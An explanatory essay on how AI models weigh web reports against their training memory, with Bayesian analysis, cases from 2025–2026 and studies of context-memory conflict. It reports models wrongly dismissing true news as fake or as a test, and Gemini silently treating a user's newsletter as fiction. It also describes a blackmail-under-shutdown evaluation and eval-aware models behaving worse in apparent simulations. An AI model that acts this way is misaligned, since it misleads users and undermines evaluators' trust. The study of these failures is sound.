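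Hume advised giving little credit to reports that flatter the reporter or the reporter's family or country. A shop would call its own kettle the best on the market whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the same shop announces that the kettle can catch fire, the ratio is high, because few shops would invent that. Hume would most trust witnesses who have a reputation to lose and who report public events in places where others would expose a lie. By that test, a company is a good source for the names of its directors, even though it has a motive to boast about its products.

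It helps to ask who would gain if a reader believed this detail. A fraudster could profit from a false telephone number for a bank, but a false score for a 1954 football match is of little use to anyone.

Earman notes that two people can both obey Bayes' rule and still disagree about how often witnesses of some kind are mistaken. Records of past reports can narrow the disagreement, but someone must first decide which reports are relevant. The religious enthusiasts in Hume's examples may have a poor record as a group, even though those among them who took care to keep false miracles out of the canon may have a good one. Similarly, a news site's error rate can differ from the rate for news sites in general and from the rate for its own stories about resignations, and there may be very few of those stories to judge by.

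### A reader that cannot leave the library

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence of a speaker's honesty before believing anything the speaker says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* surveys the debate. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), which argues that present models can't make assertions, points out that the debate is about what justifies the hearer. It therefore applies to models when they read reports, whether or not they can make assertions.

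Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a report reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on other people's reports. Their best argument is that without this requirement, a person could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger as long as there was no evidence against the claim. Some reductionists want reasons to trust testimony in general, but to check Alice I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may have to ask Carly, and so on, either in a circle or without end. No one has time to confirm much of history or medicine in person, either. Testimony also varies in reliability, even from the same people. Friends are reliable about the music they like and less so about politics.

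Other reductionists require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. I have such reasons if a friend has often told me about new puppies and I have seen the puppy each time. But a three-year-old has no comparable record for a parent, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear. Psychological evidence also suggests that people are bad at telling when a report is false, though some researchers dispute this.

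Non-reductionists, following Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, say that a hearer may believe a report unless there is some reason to doubt it. Reid thought that people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that they have some sense of when not to believe. This view explains the child and the traveller, but it has more difficulty with the blogger and with a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In her case, someone sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and contains a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Nothing counts against the report, but the finder has no idea whether these aliens tell the truth, so believing it looks irrational.

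A language model can't go and see for itself whether a report is true. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that a text-only model has contact with the world only through the people who supply its training data and rate its answers. Current models can also run programs and examine images, which helps them check mathematics or a photographed receipt, but seldom helps them check who runs a company.

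Strict reductionism would therefore rule out almost all of a model's evidence, including both the retrieved page and the model's memory, since that memory also comes from what people wrote. The model never observed that Berg was in charge, so when a page contradicts its memory, one set of reports contradicts another. The memory may still be the better evidence because it can draw on thousands of documents, but it deserves no extra weight just for being memory.

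Non-reductionism fits better as a starting point, since a model, like the child, has to begin by taking some reports on trust. But Reid's case rests on the habits of people talking to each other, and a good part of the web is more like the aliens' notebook, text of unknown origin and purpose. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that a text-trained model inherits the products of human testimony but isn't a normal hearer who trusts a speaker under shared norms. The paper also predicts that training preserves the general features of a practice better than the identity of particular sources. A model might then be able to recognize the features of reliable reports without being able to identify the source of its own belief about Berg.

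In Bayesian terms, the two camps disagree about the likelihood ratio for a report from an unknown source. The reductionist starts at 1 and the non-reductionist somewhat higher. A compromise in the philosophical literature seems to suit a model best. On this view, if the speaker is in fact reliable, the hearer needs only enough reason to make belief not irrational. A model would then start with a modest presumption in favour of ordinary reports, which further evidence could strengthen or cancel. The presumption would be larger for a train operator's timetable than for an anonymous post about a celebrity. The model can't confirm these starting points from text alone, but its developers can check them against what actually happened and train the model accordingly.

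### Why independent agreement counts

A reader who can't check any single report can still learn a lot by comparing reports. In the earlier lottery with 1,000 tickets, a witness might be right only 30% of the time and otherwise name a wrong number at random. If she reports number 79, the probability that 79 won is 30%. If a second, equally poor witness independently reports 79 as well, the probability rises to 99.5%, because two people who are both wrong would rarely name the same wrong number.

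Earman gives the general condition. Witnesses don't have to be right more often than not. Each only has to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. With *n* independent reports of equal quality,

odds after the reports = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^n.

Reports with a likelihood ratio of 1 add nothing, however many there are. But at a ratio of 2, which is weak evidence, fourteen reports are enough to make an event with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 more likely than not. The mathematician Charles Babbage used this argument against Hume in 1838 to claim that enough independent witnesses could overcome any improbability. Hume had nearly conceded this in one imaginary case, writing that if authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days in January 1600, philosophers ought to accept it.

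How much several reports should count together depends on whether they are independent. Two reports are independent if, once we fix whether the event happened, the appearance of one does not change the probability of the other. An anonymous essay of 1699 gave the combined assurance of *N* witnesses as 1 − (1 − a)^N, where *a* is the assurance that each gives alone. By this formula, ten witnesses at 50% each give 99.9%, however they are connected. Earman objects that this result requires either an implausible notion of independence or special circumstances. A language model makes the same error when it counts search results and treats the total as proof.

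Many web pages derive from a single press release or agency story, though the dependence is often partial. Suppose a second outlet would run a true story about the bank 80% of the time, but would also run a false one 40% of the time once the first outlet had published it, because it tends to copy without checking. Its report is then twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false, which raises the probability that the bank has closed from 9% to 17%, far short of 99%. Details can help show how independent a report is. A second reporter has probably done some work if they interviewed a different employee, but probably hasn't if they repeat the first reporter's misspelling.

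If a search returns a page published before the training cutoff, the model may have been trained on that page. If so, the page's agreement with what the model learned is not independent confirmation.

A report can also lose accuracy as it is retold. If each of five people passes a story on correctly nine times in ten, it survives the whole chain 59% of the time. Hume discussed this problem in connection with the Gospels and replied that printers and copyists are faithful enough to do little harm. Exact copies on the web also do little harm, but they add no independent evidence. Paraphrases and summaries are riskier because each one could change "may resign" to "has resigned".

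### When silence is evidence

A search that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio. It is the chance of finding nothing if the event happened, divided by the chance of finding nothing if it did not. For example, after a single report that a large bank has closed, the odds that it has are 1 to 10. The model then searches the national newspapers and finds no mention of a closure. If the bank had closed, the chance of finding nothing would be perhaps 2%, and if it had not, finding nothing would be almost certain. The ratio is about 1 to 50, so the odds fall to about 1 to 500, a probability of 0.2%.

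Suppose a report that a small museum has a new director starts at the same odds. Newspapers ignore most such appointments, so the chance of finding no coverage might be 90% even if the report is true. An equally thorough search that finds nothing then lowers the probability only from 9% to 8%.

The absence of other reports is strong evidence against a claim only if other sources would probably have learned of the event and published it, and the search would probably have found what they published. Search engines used to be very slow to pick up new pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina, writing when Google was a young company, cite a finding that popular search engines took up to six months to index one. Important news now turns up far sooner, but an empty result still means little if the search was run minutes after the event, or if it was run in English and the event was a provincial election in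 Indonesia.

The absence of a denial is weaker evidence that a claim is true than it looks. Hume tells of Alexander, a false prophet who started out in Paphlagonia, a remote part of Asia Minor. Hume thought the philosophers would have exposed him in Athens, but no one in Paphlagonia had enough authority to do so, and his fame spread to Rome. Hume adds that educated people usually laugh at such stories and don't collect the facts that would refute them. Similarly, a rumour about an obscure clinic may go unchallenged online because the people who know better have never read it.

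A model may also have no memory of a reported event, and how much this counts against the report depends on whether the event is dated before the training cutoff. If a page describes an earthquake that destroyed a capital city in 2015, a model trained on text up to 2026 should have learned of it from thousands of documents, so having no memory of it is strong evidence that the page is false. If the page dates the earthquake to a month after the cutoff, the model would have no memory of it whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the missing memory is no reason to doubt the report. The ratio is somewhere in between for the last few months before the cutoff, which the training data may cover thinly.

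## Why do models sometimes treat true news as fiction?

Since late 2025, users have published conversations in which an AI model denied true news or, in its reasoning, treated the news as invented. These reports can't show how common the behaviour is, because people seldom write up a conversation that went well. But several quote the model at length, so readers can see where its reasoning fails.

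### Gemini 3 and the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Karpathy's account in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. Karpathy showed the model articles, pictures and Google Image results. It replied that he had faked them all with generative AI, and pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as proof. He later realised that he had left the search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

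According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024. Karpathy also thought he might have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. If so, the prompt may have included a date that supported the model's mistake.

The released version had similar trouble even with the correct date in its system prompt. Alice Blair asked it to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning that Google showed her, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model placed November 18, 2025 in the future, took OpenAI's GPT-5 for an imaginary model, and concluded that the newsletter was "a purely fictional scenario". It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this. The model had planned to check the text for flow, clarity and internal consistency, which suits a novel, but a newsletter also needs to be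 checked for false statements.

Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, found the same habit in February 2026, with search working. When he asked Gemini who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described 2026 news about a second Trump term as "alternate reality or satire". When he asked about a talk show the vice president had hosted, its reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and the question as a possible test, but the model planned to answer from the results anyway. Kaufman says it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text on the supposed hypothetical.

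His request for the most surprising events of 2026 so far was riskier. In its reasoning, the model considered whether the system clock was wrong or the request was a test, then assumed that the user wanted a forecast written as current news. It had already searched for scheduled events to include. A model that does this could easily report a planned event as one that happened.

Blair was using the model about ten months after its January 2025 cutoff and Kaufman about a year after, both ordinary gaps for a model in service.

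### A captured president and a Nobel Prize

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *WIRED*, asked several AI services about it. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that Claude and Google's Gemini got the news right, while ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity denied it. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and social media had caused confusion. Perplexity wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Perplexity's evidence predated the capture, so it could not contradict the report.

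These particular errors did not last long. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later and found the problem gone. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5 and got the right answer (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?*, 2026). The news site Republic World (2026) questioned four services at about the same time and found most of them accurate.

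On January 6, 2026, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize, which she won in October 2025 (Earp 2026, *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*). ChatGPT answered that she had not won it, that she had won the Sakharov Prize instead, a human rights award from the European Parliament, and that people often confused the two. Earp pasted in a sentence from that week's *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel. ChatGPT replied that the newspaper was wrong and should print a correction.

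The explanation was plausible because Machado had shared the Sakharov Prize in 2024 and newspapers sometimes mix up prizes. But an error of that size in the *Times* would have been more unusual than a gap in the model's memory of recent months.

The longest example is *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite. It reproduces a conversation from spring 2026 in which ChatGPT still denied Maduro's capture months after it happened. The blogger pasted a list of sources that included CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and the Library of Congress. ChatGPT suggested that a search program had invented the list, or that the pages were vandalised or forged. Some caution was fair, since a bare list of names is easy to make up, but the list was also easy to check.

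The same blog reprints an account by Abe Gurko, who was using ChatGPT to edit an essay that mentioned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT insisted that Eric Adams was still mayor but eventually conceded the point. Gurko then wrote an essay about the argument and showed ChatGPT the edited text. ChatGPT again flagged Mamdani's title as an error and told Gurko not to publish. A writer who knew less about New York might have accepted the false correction and published it.

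### The argument from missing memory

Most of these denials are too short to contain an argument, but the blog's transcript sets one out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If this event had happened, I would have a record of it.
2. I have no record of it.
3. Therefore it did not happen.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so one of them must be wrong. The first premise is reasonable for a major event well before the cutoff, but it fails for later events, because a model's lack of memory of them is no evidence either way. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid.

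ChatGPT defended the premise by pointing to the size of the event. It wrote that the capture of a head of state would leave "a massive, undeniable trail across global reporting". That is true, but the trail would be in newspapers published after January 3, which could not have been in the training data of a model finished before then. Because the event was so large, a single search was certain to find plenty of the coverage that ChatGPT said was missing, and the blogger's list was a sample of it.

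Once the model had rejected the list, its argument was circular. It treated reports of the capture as fabrications because the capture had not happened, and cited the lack of genuine reports as evidence that it had not. No further article could change this conclusion, however good its source.

If a search of the major newspapers had found no report of the capture, that would have been real evidence against it. Phrases such as "no credible evidence" and Perplexity's "not supported by credible reporting" suggest to a reader that the system has made such a search. They are misleading when the system has relied only on its memory.

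The second premise is also less secure than it looks, because models often misreport what they learned in training. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' accuracy on dated facts with how often they claimed to know about each period. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance after the second quarter of 2021 but claimed knowledge until the first quarter of 2023. Its maker gives a cutoff of December 2023, ten quarters after its measured knowledge ran out. If Llama had no record of an event reported in 2022, that would be weak evidence that the event didn't happen. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models stayed near chance throughout but claimed knowledge until 2024. The leading models in the study underreported their knowledge. So when a model reports that it has no record of an event, it may never have learned about it, or it may have learned about it and failed to report it.

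The reasoning also depends on an unstated assumption about the date. Comparing the date of the raid with the model's cutoff would show that the first premise is false. But if the model assumes the present is 2024, the page seems to come from the future, and forgery looks like the natural explanation. Karpathy's case shows how hard it is to argue with a model that makes this assumption. Any real photograph has odd details, and a model that already treats the photograph as fake can cite them as proof.

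### The argument from staging

Kaufman's and Blair's examples contain a different argument:

1. This material has dates in the future, unfamiliar names and dramatic events.
2. Developers test models on invented material that looks like this.
3. Therefore this is a test, and the events are invented.

There is a good deal of truth in the second premise. For example, Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes an experiment in which the model plays an AI at a fictional company. An executive plans to erase the AI within seven minutes, and its inbox contains proof that this executive is having an affair. The chief executive is on a flight and can't be reached. The experiment measures whether the model resorts to blackmail.

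Some researchers do plant false facts in prompts, as models sometimes suspect, and some also try to make those facts more convincing. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, generated about ten thousand false facts and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on documents that treated them as true. They wanted a model that would believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the share of answers that treated the false fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%.

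The method worked less well for facts dated after the model's cutoff. The model tended to attribute those facts to its prompt, which Sutradhar and Roger count as a failure because they wanted it to treat the facts as its own knowledge. But a model that reads news has reason to keep track of where a report came from, and it can do so while still using the report.

The argument is weak where it moves from unfamiliar to staged. Suppose that 10% of a model's conversations are tests, and that half of the tests contain material dated after its training cutoff. In ordinary use, a search about current events nearly always returns such material. The material is then about half as likely to appear in a test as in ordinary use, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it lowers the chance of a test from 10% to about 5%. A model should expect new names and recent dates in real use, and they are no reason to suspect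 a test.

Details that all push towards one choice are better evidence of staging. The blackmail experiment combined an affair, a seven-minute deadline and an absent boss, which would be rare in a real office. Kaufman's question about the Department of War had no such details.

Even if a question is a test, the event it describes may be real. Barrett and the Tow Center were testing the services when they asked about Maduro, and his capture was real. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can handle recent news has a good reason to test it with real news.

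### Answering without settling the question

A model may be unable to tell whether it is in a test. For questions of fact it rarely needs to, because the same answer is usually right either way. If a real user asks who leads a department, they need the name that good current sources give, and that name is also the correct answer in a test of whether the model can use search results. The model should look for signs that a page is unreliable, whether a false page would have been planted by a tester or a fraudster. If the user has openly set up a story, the model can answer within it.

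The hard case is a planted report with no visible flaw, because a model that weighed the evidence would accept it. A model that denied everything unfamiliar would be right about this report by luck, but it would also reject many true ones. If half of all tests about the news use invented events, 2% of reports in ordinary use are false, and the chance of a test is 10%, then an unfamiliar report is true about 93% of the time. During a casual coding task, Blair once asked Gemini 3 how likely it was that it was being evaluated, and its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. Under the same assumptions, even a 65% chance of a test would leave the report true about two times in three.

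The result depends on the assumption about tests. If every test used invented events, a report would have a 65% chance of being false. Even then, denying a real report would do more harm than believing an invented one, because a model that believes an invented report in a test misleads nobody outside the test, while a model that denies a real one tells someone that Venezuela still has its old president. A model can also say which sources it is relying on, which is honest whether or not it is being tested.

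A model that thinks nothing is real may also act with less care. Google DeepMind's researchers studied this in three sets of artificial scenarios, including the blackmail experiment. Another model read Gemini's reasoning and recorded what kind of situation Gemini thought it was in. Gemini behaved unethically less often when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The researchers don't claim that the beliefs caused the behaviour. But a model that mistakes 2026 for a simulation could treat work for a real person as if it had no consequences, so it should act as though the consequences were real.

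### What causes the denials

One proposed cause is the training text. Nobody writing before January 2025 could report factually on events in November 2025, so any page that described those events as past or present had to be fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model trained on such text can learn to treat accounts of later dates as unreal, a rule that always holds in training but becomes useless once the model is deployed.

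This fits the reasoning about satire and fictional projections that Kaufman quotes. It also fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that the year implied by a model's verb tenses barely changes when a prompt states a new date. Neither is a direct test. All models learn from text with this property, yet Claude and Gemini reported Maduro's capture correctly, so the training text can't be the whole explanation.

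Post-training is another possible cause. Blair guessed that Google had trained Gemini 3 so heavily on evaluations that it expected one everywhere, and that nobody at the company removed the habit because the same training raised its scores. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) suggested that the suspicion was a side effect of training against prompt injection, since attackers often try to convince a model of strange things about its situation. A developer could test these conjectures by asking the same questions of versions of the model saved before and after each stage of post-training, but outsiders can't do this for Gemini.

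Some suspicion of false premises is useful. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes questions that the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. ChatGPT's reply to Earp began by promising to clear up a common confusion, which would have been appropriate if there had been one.

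Overconfidence may have made matters worse, because a model that rarely declines to answer will tend to deny events missing from its training data. Mowshowitz reports a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly, the best result at the time. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5.1 gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it did not get right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 26%.

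The third explanation, that the system never searched, has the best evidence. Karpathy's model corrected itself as soon as he turned search on. In the Maduro case, the Tow Center points out that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, yet by January 5 ChatGPT had searched and answered correctly. The Tow Center blames the automated systems that decide when a question needs a search. Perplexity told *WIRED* that its system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources. Comparing ChatGPT's earlier and later answers is not a controlled experiment, since coverage of the raid had grown in the meantime and OpenAI may have changed something. The comparison still undermines the view that such errors are unavoidable because a model's knowledge is fixed at training.

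But a missing search explains only why a model doesn't know the news, not why it denies it. Without search, ChatGPT could have told Barrett that the capture might have happened after its training ended and that it had no way to check. A missing search also doesn't explain the doubts Kaufman quotes about search results, or ChatGPT's rejection of the passage Earp supplied. Those failures probably come from what the models learned in training, although it isn't clear at which stage.

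### Do newer models still do this?

There is little evidence on models from the second half of 2026, and the latest denials described here date from spring. On May 22 the blogger asked ChatGPT again about New York's mayor, and it withdrew its earlier claim. In its next message it wrote that it had overcorrected and had never had evidence for either answer. This was less wrong than a flat denial, but ChatGPT still had not looked up the answer.

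In August, a user posted a complaint on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*. The user said that this small model was reluctant to search for recent products even when its instructions included the date and its training cutoff. The complaint relies largely on the model's own analysis of its failings, and it is more about outdated answers than about the model calling real news fake. In July, Anthropic was still telling Claude Opus 5 about recent events in its system prompt, which suggests that the company did not consider the problem solved.

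NPR's encouraging results from August don't establish whether the newest models still treat true news as fiction, because the test used false stories. A chatbot that denied every surprising claim would have scored very well. Answering the question would require a test that mixes false stories with equally surprising true ones from after each model's cutoff and counts the errors on each kind separately.

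## What do models do when a page contradicts their memory?

Published conversations show that models can reject true news, but measuring how often a page changes a model's answer requires experiments. Researchers usually ask a model a question without any document to find out what it learned in training. They then ask again with a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model switches. In most recent versions of these experiments, models switch readily even when the passage is false. This seems inconsistent with models' denials of Maduro's capture, and part of the explanation is how researchers created the conflicting passages.

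### The experiments of 2021 to 2024

In an early and influential experiment, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues took questions paired with passages containing the answer and replaced the answer in each passage with another name. A passage about a film might then credit the wrong director while the rest of the text stayed the same. The models they tested were trained specifically to answer questions from passages, but they often gave the original name anyway. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) puts the share of such answers at about 47% across seven models. The 2021 result suggested that models tend to answer from memory even when a page contradicts it, and that giving them a search tool might not help much.

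Xie and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024). A passage with a swapped name is often incoherent because the other details still describe the original person. Xie's team instead had a language model write a fluent passage supporting the false answer. Jeripity Venkata reports that models adopted that answer about 96% of the time when they read only that passage. When they also read a passage that supported their memory, they often stuck with what they remembered. After this study, people worried less that models would ignore what they read and more that they would believe any well-written page.

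Coherence may not explain the whole difference, because the two teams also tested different kinds of model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave the same 31 open models either one false sentence or a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. In every model, the passage increased the share of answers that followed the false claim. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and the range was 1 to 57.

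ClashEval, a benchmark that Wu, Wu and Zou published in 2024, varied how wrong the page was, for example by giving a drug dose that was slightly or wildly off. On more than 1,200 questions, six leading models of the time replaced a correct answer with the page's false one over 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was further from the truth, and when they had given a higher probability to their own answer. This looked more like weighing evidence than the earlier results did, although the models still accepted far too many errors.

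These four experiments all used false passages, but Kortukov and colleagues (2024) used true ones in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They took five existing sets of questions paired with documents, asked three open models the questions alone, and kept those where the model's answer conflicted with the document. Llama 2 7B's answers conflicted with the documents on 28% of the questions in one set and 82% in another, which came from news articles. When the models were then shown the documents, updates failed less often than earlier work had suggested. Failures were more likely when the model's own wrong answer also appeared in the document.

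Kortukov's design is closer to real news because the page is right and the model is wrong. But when a small model misses a question about a news article, it is often guessing rather than recalling an outdated fact, and a guess is easy to override. A model that learned from thousands of pages that Anna Berg heads a company has a much stronger memory to overcome. A report of her departure will also usually mention her name, and Kortukov's team saw more failures when the page mentioned the model's wrong answer.

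### Newer models and a single false sentence

Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a given film. He divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. For each question he wrote one sentence that stated a false answer as fact, with no source or date.

In one condition, the model read the false sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered the question from memory, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed, followed by the false sentence and the same question. In a smaller test with 100 of the questions, the model received an instruction to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that adopted the false claim.

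| Model | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

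Four of the five models adopted a bare false sentence about a famous subject at least 94% of the time. Llama was the exception, and some of the sentences it rejected were absurd. One named an Assyrian king as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator, and another named as the director of *Breaking Bad* someone who had died decades before the series was made.

Once a model had given its own answer, it was usually less likely to change it. Claude and GPT-5.5 kept their answers about famous subjects more than a quarter of the time. The same thing may have happened to Earp, who showed ChatGPT the *New York Times* sentence only after it had denied Machado's prize. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having answered from the effect of being told that a source disagrees, because the second message came after the model's answer and also mentioned the disagreement. Putting "You said"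 and the earlier answer in a single message to Claude or GPT-5.5 had much less effect. If having answered is the cause, a model should search before it gives its first answer, because a page it finds afterwards is less likely to change that answer.

Even then, both models adopted the false claim in most cases. About a quarter of DeepSeek's answers gave neither name, so its lower figures make it seem to have kept to its memory more often than it did.

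### What makes a model follow the page

The clearest factor is how well the model knows the fact. In the condition where models had already answered, Claude's odds of adopting a false claim were roughly 60% lower for a subject with ten times as many page views. *KARLA* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that look up facts in a database. When the researchers changed facts in the database and asked 1,072 questions about them, accuracy was 89.1% for the least popular quarter of subjects and 77.8% for the most popular.

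Popularity is only a rough measure of what a model knows. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly and DeepSeek 40%, so on many of them the model had no correct answer in memory. When he reminded Llama of its earlier answer, it adopted the false claim 83% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 57% of the time if it had been right.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models were more likely to keep to memory when asked about more popular countries. Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested, showed no such effect. A model trained on enough text may have learned even obscure capitals so well that further mentions make no difference. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, partly because the smallest ones had little to rely on. Some of the smallest could not name the author of any book in the test, even with no false claim in the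 prompt.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answer more than what the model knows. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This may be because "of course" usually introduces common knowledge in ordinary text. The models were given raw prompts and their answers were capped at ten tokens, which left no room to reason, so an assistant in normal use may be less sensitive to wording.

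Two more of their tests suggest that small models sometimes copy a name they have recently read. When the sentence said that the capital of Poland was *not* London, the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open research models, answered London about as often as before. The largest did so 42 percentage points less often. Writing the false sentence twice, which adds no evidence, raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

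The position of the claim has no consistent effect. Pythia-2.8B adopted a false claim 92.5% of the time when 128 tokens of text about plant cells separated the claim from the question, and 40.7% of the time when the claim came after that text, directly before the question. But in many of the Qwen3 and Ministral models, unrelated text between the claim and the question made the false answer less common. Post-training had no consistent effect either. It reduced reliance on memory by an average of 13 points in Qwen3 and increased it by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral.

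Instructions have the largest effect on the commercial models. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to answer only from the document, they adopted the false claim nearly every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted it at most 12% of the time. He suggests that developers could protect models by telling them to check unverified claims against what they know. But that instruction would also make a model reject true news that contradicts its outdated knowledge.

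*Task Matters* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in open models. Repeating a claim or adding an explanation for it made the models rely more on the supplied text. This helped when the task was to answer from the text and hurt when the task needed the model's own knowledge.

### Are changing facts harder to correct?

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) from Augenstein's group found that models resist contradictions more when a fact can change. They used Wikipedia's edit histories to sort 5,689 questions into static facts, temporal facts that change over time, and disputable facts that depend on viewpoint. They replaced the true answer in a Wikipedia passage with a false one. In her keynote, Augenstein says the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance to the passage is how changeable the fact is, ahead of popularity.

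Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. Llama 2 adopted the passage's answer for 73% of static facts, 58% of temporal facts and 51% of disputable ones. When it didn't, it usually gave something other than its original answer, which it repeated exactly in only 4%, 7% and 9% of all cases. Without a passage, the model had answered fewer than a quarter of the static and temporal questions correctly, so it often had no accurate memory for the passage to contradict.

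Another 2024 benchmark, MuLan, gave the opposite result. Fierro and colleagues chose facts that a model knew well and prompted it with "Imagine that", followed by a false statement and an unfinished sentence to complete. When Dey repeated the test, Llama 2 Chat switched to the false answer for 52% of changing facts and 39% of fixed ones, and Falcon, another open model, did so for 65% and 35%.

Dey and colleagues then applied each team's method to the other's questions. On MuLan's questions, facts that change were easier to override than facts that don't, whichever method was used. On DynamicQA's questions, they were harder to override in three of four models. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the questions. DynamicQA classified a fact as temporal by counting edits, and 1,369 of its 2,495 temporal facts had only one more edit than the static ones. An edit may just correct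 a mistake or replace a name with a synonym. Some of the questions were about who directed a film, which doesn't change.

MuLan's labels are better because it uses kinds of fact that can change over time. But its result is not general either. Of three sizes of Gemma 3, only the middle one adopted false answers more often for changing facts, and the other two showed almost no difference. Also, a model told to "imagine that" something is true can do so without believing it.

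The claim that changing facts are especially hard to correct therefore has weak support. Jeripity Venkata also found that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict resistance to correction, but nearly all his questions were about facts that never change. Neither DynamicQA nor MuLan tested a change that had really happened. For its changing facts, MuLan substituted a random answer of the right type, such as another person's name.

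### When the experimenter decides which answer is right

The same behaviour counts as a failure in some of these studies and a success in others. Longpre and colleagues counted keeping the true name as an error because the task was to answer from the passage, while ClashEval counted keeping the true value as correct. MuLan calls it a successful update when a model adopts a falsehood. Each choice suits the study's purpose, but none of the resulting scores measures whether a model can tell when to believe a page.

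An experiment with only false pages has the same weakness as NPR's test with false stories, because a model that always sticks with its original answer would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The same model would get zero if every page were true and corrected its memory.

The right response also depends on how likely the model's memory is to be wrong, not just on the quality of the page. The report that made Berg's departure 93% likely had a likelihood ratio of 50. A film's director doesn't change, so a report that names a different one can be right only if the model learned the fact wrongly. If the odds of that are 1 to 1,000, a report with the same ratio raises them to 1 to 20, or about 5%. A good model would accept the first report and reject the second, so we could learn very little from its overall rate of following pages on a test that mixed the two kinds of fact.

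For films and capital cities, a model is right to favor its memory over a contradicting page more strongly when the subject is popular and so well covered in its training data. But popularity reflects how much people have written about a subject, and has little to do with how often the facts change. The name of the US president appears very often in training data, and elections can change it every four years. A model that favors its memory most on the best-known facts will therefore make its most visible mistakes after an election.

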